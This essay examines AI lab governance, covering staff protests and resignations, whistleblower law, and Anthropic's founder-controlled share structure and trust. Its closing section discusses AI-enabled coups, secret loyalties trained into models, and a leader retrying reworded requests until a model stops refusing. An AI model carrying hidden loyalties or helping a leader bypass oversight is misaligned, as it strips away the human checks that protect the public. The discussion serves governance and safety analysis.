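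Anthropic, run by former colleagues, also made it easier for later critics to leave OpenAI. Jan Leike and John Schulman both moved there in 2024. Each could continue his research at Anthropic, so he had less reason to stay and fight. The absence of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI may also have mattered in November 2023, because a senior group that distrusted Altman might have given other employees someone else to follow, though a dozen more dissenters could hardly have changed the result of the staff letter by their numbers alone.

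The departure is consistent with both commitment to the mission and loyalty to Amodei or the group. To tell these apart, we would need to know whether the others would have left without him, and whether they would have stayed under Altman if he had adopted their safety policies. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to pursue your own with people you trust. This suggests he wanted to be in charge as well as to change particular policies. That is compatible with sincere commitment to a mission, but it makes the departure weaker evidence of commitment than a protest by people with no leader or company to promote.

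The same question now applies to Anthropic's staff. Those who joined because they trusted its founders more than Altman would most clearly show commitment to the mission if they opposed the founders over a broken safety promise.

### Critics who have already left

Former employees can oppose a leader without fearing for their jobs. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. An amicus brief lets people who are not parties to a case offer the court information or arguments. The former employees accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them to it (Goldman, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*).

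Less than two weeks later, five of the twelve signed an open letter with four other former employees and more than 20 outside experts. They asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop a restructuring of OpenAI that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI had to restructure by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment.

The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI in the restructuring completed that October. This was the main thing the letter's signers wanted, but they were only one source of pressure. Musk was also suing, though his lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, and a coalition of charities and labour groups had complained to California. The attorneys general were probably more important than the letter because they had legal power over the restructuring.

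OpenAI's spokesperson said that some of these former employees now worked at Anthropic, which would make loyalty to a competitor a possible motive. The group behind the open letter replied that none of its signers from OpenAI worked there. The brief might also have helped Musk, who runs another competitor, but devotion to him is an unlikely explanation because the signers had asked the attorneys general for the same thing they wanted from the court. Any signers who still held OpenAI equity were probably also acting against their own financial interests, since investors wanted the restructuring.

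Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is even harder to explain as loyalty to a rival. He had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first", according to People Matters' *AI firms gambling with our lives*. He left about ten weeks before Anthropic went public and presumably gave up any shares he had not yet earned.

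Coxon's posts reportedly reached more than 100 million people overnight (Huamani, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). People had resigned from labs with similar warnings before, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, 2026). One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public" (The Irish Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). Workers at several labs then organised, partly through a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, and some urged top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards.

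A resignation can therefore increase the number of people who object. In the earlier example, losing one strong critic lowers the expected number of objections by 0.6. If his public statement raised the 30 mild critics' chance of objecting from 20% to 30%, it would add three expected objections. Coxon's case is unusual, since most resignations attract far less attention.

The leaders responded within days. Altman told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside rival labs. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower improvement in AI models, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the effort.

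The timing suggests that the protest influenced what they said, though they were already moving that way. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement calling for tools to manage the pace of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic had backed it, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Fears*. Signing a statement that your employer supports is a weak test of mission commitment. Altman's offer also depended on the other labs slowing down, and agreeing to that is much easier than slowing down alone.

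### What overseers need to know

A board needs specifics to act on a warning that a lab is moving too fast, such as which test the lab skipped, who decided to skip it and what the executives said about it afterwards. Staff often know these details first. OpenAI's directors learned of the unreviewed release in India because an employee happened to mention it to one of them after a meeting.

An employee who knows of a problem may have promised to keep the company's affairs confidential, may not know which director to approach, or may fear losing her job. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee,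 which she denies, and that her objections were not a factor. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but the dismissal might still discourage colleagues with similar concerns from raising them.

Financial pressure kept some people silent even after they had left. Until May 2024, OpenAI's standard exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. People who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, which they had already earned. The company could also let them keep their equity but exclude them from tender offers, where they could sell it.

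Kokotajlo refused to sign away his freedom to criticise OpenAI, though this put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. Few people would do the same, even if they thought the company was probably bluffing, because a 10% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $200,000.

Such agreements make resigning much less effective as a protest, because the lab loses the critic but colleagues, the board and the public don't learn why the person left. The agreements also make later resignations harder to interpret, since someone who leaves quietly may have had no complaint or may have sold the right to voice one.

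OpenAI reversed the policy after press coverage. It apologised, dropped the clause from its standard papers and said that it had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would. It also released former employees from their promises not to criticise it, except where the company had promised not to criticise them. Altman said he had not known about the threat to equity, although his signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over it. He may have signed them without reading them closely, which would mean that the chief executive did not know how his company was keeping people quiet.

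Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked labs to stop punishing criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to reach directors, regulators and independent experts. The four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, evidently because they still saw some danger in being named.

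OpenAI had given up its exit agreements before the letter appeared, so the letter cannot have caused that change. California later made some of what the signers wanted law, though many other people were also asking for it. The signers' motive is easier to judge than most because they came from two competing companies and asked for rules that would apply to any lab and benefit no particular leader.

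### What the law protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

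SB 53's new protection applies to "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) lists among these incidents a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and theft of model weights that causes death, injury or property damage. A covered employee can tell her company, the state attorney general or a federal authority about a danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California Legislature analysis.

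Other employees have narrower protection. California already protected any employee who reports a violation of the law, and SB 53 widens that protection by placing new legal duties on labs. For example, a large lab must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from its models. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee who reports such a statement is therefore protected. But an engineer outside the safety team who thinks a legal release could kill thousands of people does not gain the new right to report it.

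| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | In force |
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A breach of the law, including SB 53 | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Employees, contractors and former staff, among others | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | In force |
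| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees, and contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and substantial and specific dangers | Before Congress |

SB 53 also sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. To report the AI agents' messages as a catastrophic risk in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI employee would have needed reason to believe that the messages could lead to harm on that scale.

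The law's internal reporting channel may be its most useful part for a board. A lab must let covered employees report anonymously, update them every month on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, that person does not receive it, according to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. Directors can therefore learn about a chief executive's conduct from someone other than him. But quarterly sharing is slow for an AI lab. A report made in May might not reach the directors until August, too late to help prevent an attack that happened in between.

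An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she has shown that retaliation probably took place, the company has to prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Shifting the burden of proof helps the employee in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissed safety executive, where the employer controls most of the evidence.

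The European Union protects more kinds of people, but only when they report a breach of the law. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive covers people who learn of certain breaches of EU law through their work, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. They can go to the authorities without first telling their employer and, in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, to the press. The directive works through the national laws of EU countries, so it mostly helps staff in offices such as Dublin or Paris. It does little for researchers in San Francisco and gives those at Google DeepMind's London headquarters no protection under British law.

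The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. The federal law that protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" applies only to government employees. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would apply the same standard to AI companies, protecting staff who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken. Staff could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and a worker who lost her job for reporting could be reinstated with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

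The bill has not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but the bill was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

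None of these American rules was designed for the kind of protest that Altman and Amodei responded to in September. SB 53 protects reports made to an authority or within the company, but Coxon and his supporters posted on social media. An employee who stays at a lab and criticises it in public would need some other legal protection.

No employee is publicly known to have used SB 53's protections in 2026. Some may have done so without the public knowing, because the law exempts such reports from public records requests, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. From January 2027, the state attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. Very few reports could mean that labs had few serious problems, that staff were afraid to report them, or that many staff saw something worrying but doubted that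 it could kill 50 people.

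## Should founders control a lab to protect its mission?

Employees can protest, resign or report a danger to the authorities, but they seldom have a meaningful vote on who runs the lab. At most listed companies, shareholders decide that, and they may care more about profit than about the mission. Founder control takes that power away from other shareholders. Anthropic and SpaceX both listed on the stock market in 2026 with founders holding a majority of the votes.

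The argument for founder control as a way to protect a mission can be set out in four steps:

1. Outside investors will press a lab to put profit ahead of its mission.
2. The founders understand the mission better than anyone else and care about it more.
3. They will go on caring about it for as long as they have control.
4. So the founders should have enough votes to overrule the investors.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which is easy to leave out. A founder's votes protect them from investors whether or not they are faithful to the mission.

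### Whether investors would press for profit

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until the company prepared to go public. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the extra votes were meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) put chief executive Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2%. If he had delayed a profitable model for six months, a few large funds with ordinary shares could have outvoted him and tried to replace directors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, the company told investors that its new structure would make it harder to force through an unwanted merger or remove directors by a shareholder vote.

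But shareholders sometimes want more caution than management does. Activist shareholders at Meta raised concerns about children's safety at annual meetings for years. The company pushed back, and founder Mark Zuckerberg's control of the vote protected management from these investors. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

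Investors can also put pressure on a company without voting. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, and the company lists both among the main holders of a class of shares that normally has no vote. Anthropic has also agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, regardless of how much it uses. Its purchase commitments and leases due within twelve months come to $69.8 billion, about four times its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic would owe this money even if its founders held every vote, so a long delay to its models would still be expensive. It is not short of money yet, with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

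Some of the pressure comes from the founders' own strategy. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company plans to use AI to speed up AI research, and expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A founder who believes this has a reason to hurry even without pressure from investors. Founder votes therefore protect well against a shareholder revolt but only weakly against competition, which may be the greater danger to a lab's safety promises.

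### Whether founders keep to the mission

Anthropic says its seven co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and their record gives this claim some support. They left senior jobs at OpenAI to start the company, all seven are still there, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They also knew firsthand the problem of guarding a lab's mission, since Amodei had written most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

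OpenAI's history also shows why having founded a lab is a poor qualification for controlling it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever all helped found OpenAI, and each later accused or suspected another of betraying what it stood for. Anyone who wanted in 2015 to give all the votes to the founder who best understood the mission would have had little evidence for choosing among them.

The pledge to charity weakens the founders' financial motives without removing them. Each founder kept roughly 240 million shares after the listing, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. A founder who gives away 80% still has about $4 billion, and may also want the share price to rise so that the charities can pay for more vaccines. But each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, so none of them needs the price to rise to live comfortably.

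Outsiders would find it hard to tell if the founders had changed their minds, because the founders would probably keep using the same words and might not notice the change themselves. The best evidence would be a decision where keeping a specific promise would cost a lot of money. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own and that most such measures have to apply across the industry.

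These two positions could conflict within months. Suppose a rival releases a better model while Anthropic's safety tests are unfinished. If Anthropic waits and loses customers, that is fairly strong evidence that the promise still holds. If it releases its own model and publishes a new policy the same week explaining why the remaining tests were unnecessary, outsiders should become more suspicious, particularly if nobody had proposed the policy before the rival's release. One such change may have a good explanation, but several in a row that each make it easier to do what the founders already wanted would be hard to explain innocently.

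Outsiders could detect a change sooner if the company kept every dated version of its safety promises public and recorded who approved each change. It would also help to know how each founder voted, since a unanimous decision by all seven to drop a promise differs from a four-to-three vote.

### How Anthropic divides control

Anthropic has five classes of shares, set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The public can buy only Class A.

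| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | 49.9% of the vote on general matters, for all Class A shares together | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
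| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General matters include electing the three directors the trust does not choose. The Class F share's weight adjusts to the number of other votes, so it would still carry 50.1% of the vote if Anthropic doubled its Class A shares. The founders could also give away almost all their own shares without losing it, as *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) pointed out.

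Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share. A majority normally decides, though Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, says some decisions need a larger one. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, provided enough of them take part. For example, if one founder has left, the other six are split three against three, and Class A shareholders favour a proposal by 70% to 30%, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions and the proposal passes. The founders have a good reason to compromise, because a deadlock gives the decision to the investors the structure is meant to keep out.

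The founders can also vote their ordinary shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven agree, they have about 61% of the vote on general matters.

Class E shares give staff their own formal say. According to thezvi, an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares she has pledged to charity, and the class disappears when the founders' share does. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the matters Class E votes on as "specified protections". These seem to include the trust itself, because thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

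Class E ties votes to charitable pledges, which is a clever way to favour people who care about more than their own wealth. But an employee has to own a lot of shares to pledge a lot, and the people who own the most tend to be early employees, who are also the most likely to know the founders personally. A brilliant researcher who joined recently may have almost no Class E votes, while an early employee who has since moved to a minor job may have thousands of times as many. The class may therefore favour both commitment to the mission and loyalty to the leaders, and nobody could tell from the number of votes which of the two it reflects.

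### Four founders against three

Suppose four of Anthropic's founders want to sell a powerful model to a customer whom the other three consider dangerous. No class of shareholders votes on such a sale. Management decides, and the board can overrule it. The trustees cannot intervene directly, because the prospectus gives them no authority over strategy or daily management.

Any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* noted, and they could use it to get a friendlier board. Even if the other three founders and every outside shareholder voted against them, the opposition would have only about 43.5% of the vote. The four would therefore decide who fills the three seats that the trust does not control. Three seats are one short of a majority on the seven-member board, so they would still need to persuade at least one of the trust's directors.

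If Amodei were among the three, the four could probably vote him off the board. He could keep his job as chief executive without a board seat, and the four could not dismiss him from it without the support of at least one trust director. The trust's directors would therefore have the deciding votes in any serious dispute among the founders.

Staff support matters here because the founders have equal votes but very different jobs. Suppose the three who object are Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, Tom Brown, who oversees computing, and Sam McCandlish, the chief architect. If they resigned and a few hundred researchers went with them, Anthropic would lose far more than three-sevenths of what its founders contribute. Knowing this, the other four might drop the sale even though they had the votes. If the objectors had few followers, the four could safely ignore them. A trust director trying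 to settle the dispute would want to know how many staff would leave with the objectors, but would have to avoid assuming that the side with more followers was right.

### When the trust wants a new chief executive

To remove Amodei, the trust would first have to persuade its four directors, who are a majority of the board. The trustees could replace any of the four who refused.

The plan only works if all four seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that in early October 2026, before the listing, one was vacant and the chief executive could break a tied vote. If the three trust directors had voted to dismiss Amodei and the other three had voted against, Amodei could, on paper, have broken the tie in his own favour. A vacancy that looks like an administrative delay can therefore take away the trust's main power. A trust that intends to use this power should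 keep a replacement ready for every seat.

After a dismissal, the founders' best move would be to appeal to the staff. If thezvi is right that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, they could try to do so with the Class F and Class E votes. In 2023 OpenAI's staff had no vote and could only threaten to resign. Anthropic has given its staff a legal way to seek a similar result, and an employee gives up much less by voting than by quitting.

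That makes the trust's effective removal power depend heavily on what staff think of its reasons. If the trustees showed an employee with Class E shares that Amodei had concealed a failed safety test, she would face a divergence case. Her commitment to the mission would give her a reason to support his removal, but she might also admire him and worry that the shares she had pledged to charity would lose value without him. If the trustees told her nothing, she would have little reason to support them, however committed she was to the mission. A secret ballot, held after staff had a few weeks to examine the evidence, would test their motives much better than the OpenAI letter tested those of its signatories.

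The trust has an advantage that OpenAI's board lacked, because six other founders work at Anthropic and one of them might agree to take over. Several have run large parts of the company, and researchers who trust the group would then have less reason to leave. But the founders might be unwilling to replace a close colleague or, in Daniela Amodei's case, her brother. If all six refused, the trust would face a problem close to the one OpenAI's board faced in 2023, with a larger and richer company at risk.

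### Dependence on one person and on a close group

There would be no such contest at SpaceX, because Musk holds about 82.4% of the votes and needs nobody's agreement. To bring his share down to 50%, the company would have to issue new one-vote shares equal to about 65% of all existing votes. Amodei needs three other founders to agree before he can direct the Class F share.

Control by one person has some advantages. Investors know whose judgement they are relying on, and a quarrel among the owners can't paralyse the company. Musk also has a large financial stake, so his mistakes cost him money. If Amodei still owned 2% of Anthropic, a decision that cost its shareholders $100 billion would cost him about $2 billion. A founder with a small stake has less to lose by putting the mission first, but also by being reckless with other people's money.

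A group protects a mission better than one person only if its members think independently. Suppose each of seven founders has a 20% chance of abandoning the mission within ten years. If they change their minds independently, the chance that a majority abandon it is about 3%. If they always change their minds together, the chance is 20%, the same as for a single founder.

Anthropic's seven founders probably fall between these extremes. They have been colleagues for years, two of them are siblings, and they have similar holdings in the company. They all believe that building advanced AI carefully is better than leaving it to others, and if that belief is wrong, they are likely to be wrong together. Their loyalty to each other may have helped them leave OpenAI and stay united since, but it could also make it difficult for any one of them to vote against Amodei.

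Anthropic probably depends less on any one founder than SpaceX does on Musk, but it may depend heavily on its founders as a group. If each of the seven had an independent 5% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that five or more would leave in the same year would be about six in a million. A 1% chance of a quarrel that drove out five of them would be a far greater risk. The risk of a quarrel deserves more concern because several of the founders have already left an employer at about the same time over disagreements with its leader.

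In 2017, OpenAI's founders were considering a for-profit company and argued about Musk's wish to control it. Altman testified at the 2026 trial that Musk had said control might pass to his children if he died. The exact words are uncertain, because Altman was a defendant in Musk's lawsuit and was recalling a conversation from nearly nine years before. Whatever Musk said, founder control raises the problem of inheritance. A founder might deserve control because he understands the mission and has worked for it. But unless he or the company has arranged otherwise, his shares will pass to heirs who may not share that understanding or commitment.

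Anthropic's founders avoided this problem by giving the decisive votes to a company in which only founders are members, so they had to decide who counted as a founder. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and people often call him a co-founder, but he has no say over the Class F share.

### Guardians whom nobody can remove

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, argues that guardians of a company's mission do harm when nobody can remove them. His example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that an independent board would protect its social mission. Unilever could not dismiss the independent members, who chose their own successors.

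In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In response, several American states restricted their investments in its parent company, Unilever. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream there, and the independent board that guards Ben & Jerry's social mission sued Unilever. They settled, but the board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing it over Gaza. The dispute cost Unilever's shareholders money, and the board did not get what it wanted.

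The independent board might reply that it was doing its job. A guardian who gives way whenever the mission becomes expensive is useless, and Unilever knew about the arrangement when it bought the company. Fried's point is still serious, because people who cannot lose their positions and don't bear the costs have little reason to ask whether they have misjudged the mission. They may also start to treat their own political opinions as part of it.

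At Anthropic, the argument counts more against the founders' control than against the trust. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors, like the independent members at Ben & Jerry's, but the founders and employees can apparently overrule them. The trust also helps to choose the board of the whole company, whose directors have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, so it is less likely to fight a parent company that controls the money. Nobody outside the founders' company has a comparable power to remove the Class F share. Directors chosen by the trust can dismiss a founder from his job, but the shareholders cannot take away his vote.

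Someone other than shareholders must be able to remove the people who guard a lab's mission, because guardians cannot protect the mission from shareholders who can remove them. At OpenAI, state attorneys general can take the nonprofit's directors to court. Anthropic relies on founders, staff and trustees to check one another. That design is reasonable as long as friendships among the three groups don't keep them from disagreeing when it matters.

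The trust has other weaknesses. Company executives chose the first trustees, and the trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot read the terms on which the trustees serve or how others can overrule them. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust elects a majority of the board, but Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, later asked whether it really does and answered "Kinda".

Thezvi considers the trust a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. The trustees are probably better placed than most AI researchers to recognise a dishonest chief executive. They would find it harder to judge whether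 a test of a new model was adequate, and they might depend on the company's own staff to explain it.

Unlike the trustees, the directors they appoint can have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and the board's lead independent director, owned 9,410 shares before the listing. A charitable fund he had set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in shares. Hastings could not spend that fund's gains on himself, and $300 million is a small part of the company. It is still awkward that the fund would gain from the release of a profitable model when he is the director best placed to delay it.

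Anthropic has presented its design partly as an answer to what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Brian Israel, then its general counsel, told worried investors and customers at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. He may have been right then, when the trust did not yet elect most of the board. Now it could formally happen, because four directors could dismiss a popular chief executive in an afternoon. Anthropic also wants to be able to make decisions that hurt its financial performance, which is a more convincing reason for the design. It warns investors that it may make such decisions, so nobody who bought a Class A share can fairly complain of having been misled about who was in charge.

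Fairness to shareholders is only part of the question, because a serious mistake by Anthropic would also hurt people who own no shares. For them, the best feature of the structure is that the trust controls four board seats and the founders only three. If the founders controlled all seven, as Musk in effect controls SpaceX's board, the case for their control would depend entirely on their character. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the arrangement. The founders and the trust have not yet had an open disagreement that would test it.

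### Sunset provisions and succession plans

A *sunset provision* is a rule that ends special voting rights on a set date or after a set event. A company might end them seven years after listing, when the founder dies or leaves, or when the founder's stake falls below, say, 5%. This limits the damage if the founder turns out to have been a bad choice, and it lets investors who would refuse permanent founder control accept it for a limited period.

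Anthropic's provision depends on how many founders remain. Once the founders' company has had fewer than three eligible members for 90 days in a row, Anthropic waits another 450 days and then takes back the Class F share without payment. Founder control could therefore last about 18 months after the number of eligible founders falls below three. Even with three founders left, two of them, possibly the Amodeis, could direct 50.1% of the vote if a majority still decides.

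Founder control of Anthropic could last for decades, since Dario Amodei is in his early forties. Thezvi expects it to end well after Anthropic anticipates AI transforming the world. If so, the provision for ending it will not matter during the period when the founders say their stewardship is most needed. A fixed date, however, could end founder control during that period. A seven-year limit would end it in November 2033, which might be an especially bad time for a fight over who runs the company.

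Research on ordinary companies gives some support to a time limit on founder control. Lichtenberg quotes figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that, since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder votes caused the better returns, because investors accept unequal votes most readily from the companies they most want to own, and those companies may have done well anyway.

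The advantage seems to fade. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018) that American companies with unequal votes were valued more highly than similar companies when they listed, but that this premium disappeared within roughly six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in a 2018 speech that, seven years or more after listing, companies with permanent founder votes traded at a significant discount to those with time limits on such votes. Founders who agree to a time limit may be better managers to begin with, which could explain some of that gap.

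A founder's skills may suit a young company better than an old one, and he may stay on after he has lost interest or fallen behind. Both problems could arise at an AI lab, probably sooner than at a newspaper or a car maker. But these studies measure what shareholders gained, so a lab that gave up a hundred billion dollars to avoid releasing a dangerous model would look like a failure in all of them.

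A renewal vote might be a better sunset on founder control for a lab with a mission. The trust could decide every five years, for example, whether the founders' share continued, after hearing from staff in confidence and publishing its reasons. Trustees who take the mission seriously would probably renew the share of founders who had kept their promises, and the vote would give founders a reason to explain their decisions while they were still in control. Founders might try to get friendly trustees appointed before each vote, so the rule would work only if founders had no part in choosing trustees.

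Anthropic has gone further than most companies with its sunset provision, which settles who will have the votes but leaves the question of who will do the job to a succession plan. When the Class F share ends, Class A shareholders will elect the three directors whom the founders now choose, and the trust will keep its four. KSL reported that the board will then become staggered, with only some directors up for election each year, so a hostile investor could not replace all the elected ones at once. Power would pass mainly to the trustees.

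None of this determines who the next chief executive would be. If Amodei died tomorrow, the other six founders could still direct the Class F share, although they could split three to three, and the board would choose his successor. If SpaceX's chief executive died, it would be unclear both who would run the company and who would control the votes that decide this, because he holds those votes himself. A founder in that position can plan ahead by leaving his shares to a trust with written instructions on how to vote them, or by arranging for them to convert to ordinary shares when he dies. If the directors can't require him to do either, they can still ask which he has chosen and tell shareholders if he refuses to answer.

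## What changes when AI systems do the work of staff

A founder with most of the votes can decide what a lab does, but other people have to do it. A chief executive who wants to release an untested model needs engineers to prepare it and managers to keep quiet about the missing tests. Any of them could refuse, tell the board or resign. If AI systems did this work, far fewer people could stop the release.

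*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is mainly about how a small group could seize control of a country. It argues that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom refused to obey, and that advanced AI could replace them with systems that obey one person. It includes the heads of AI projects among the people who might use AI this way, partly because they could keep the most capable models to themselves. It also warns about secret loyalties, which someone could train into a model that others then use without knowing about them. *AIs with secret loyalties are a serious but addressable threat* (2026), by Joe Kwon, Davidson and colleagues, focuses on that danger.

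Suppose 100 employees would have to know about an improper plan, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 87%. If AI systems that never report anything replaced 95 of these employees, that chance would fall to about 10%, even though the remaining five were no more loyal than before.

AI systems that sometimes refuse would not fully restore this protection. A thousand copies of one model tend to react alike, unlike a thousand employees. A leader can also reword a request and try again in a new conversation, whereas an employee who was asked repeatedly would remember and might tell someone. If a model refused 95% of the time and each attempt were independent, 50 attempts would give the leader a 92% chance of getting what he wanted at least once.

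### How much of the work AI does now

Labs increasingly use agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own by writing code and running other software. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

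Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's prospectus does not define a contribution or give the share of this code that goes into use without human changes. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, and more than 30,000 agents were at work there at any one time in August. But none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Anthropic sells these agents, so it has a commercial reason to publicise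 such figures.

Anthropic and OpenAI still need their researchers. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold while Claude was taking over the coding. The OpenAI researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people. Some said they had developed ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

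Staff may lose some of their power to restrain a leader well before AI agents can replace them, because employees can only object to what they know about. Anthropic's engineers each now contribute more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review had already become a bottleneck by June. An engineer who cannot read most of what her agents write is less likely to notice that some of it serves an improper purpose.

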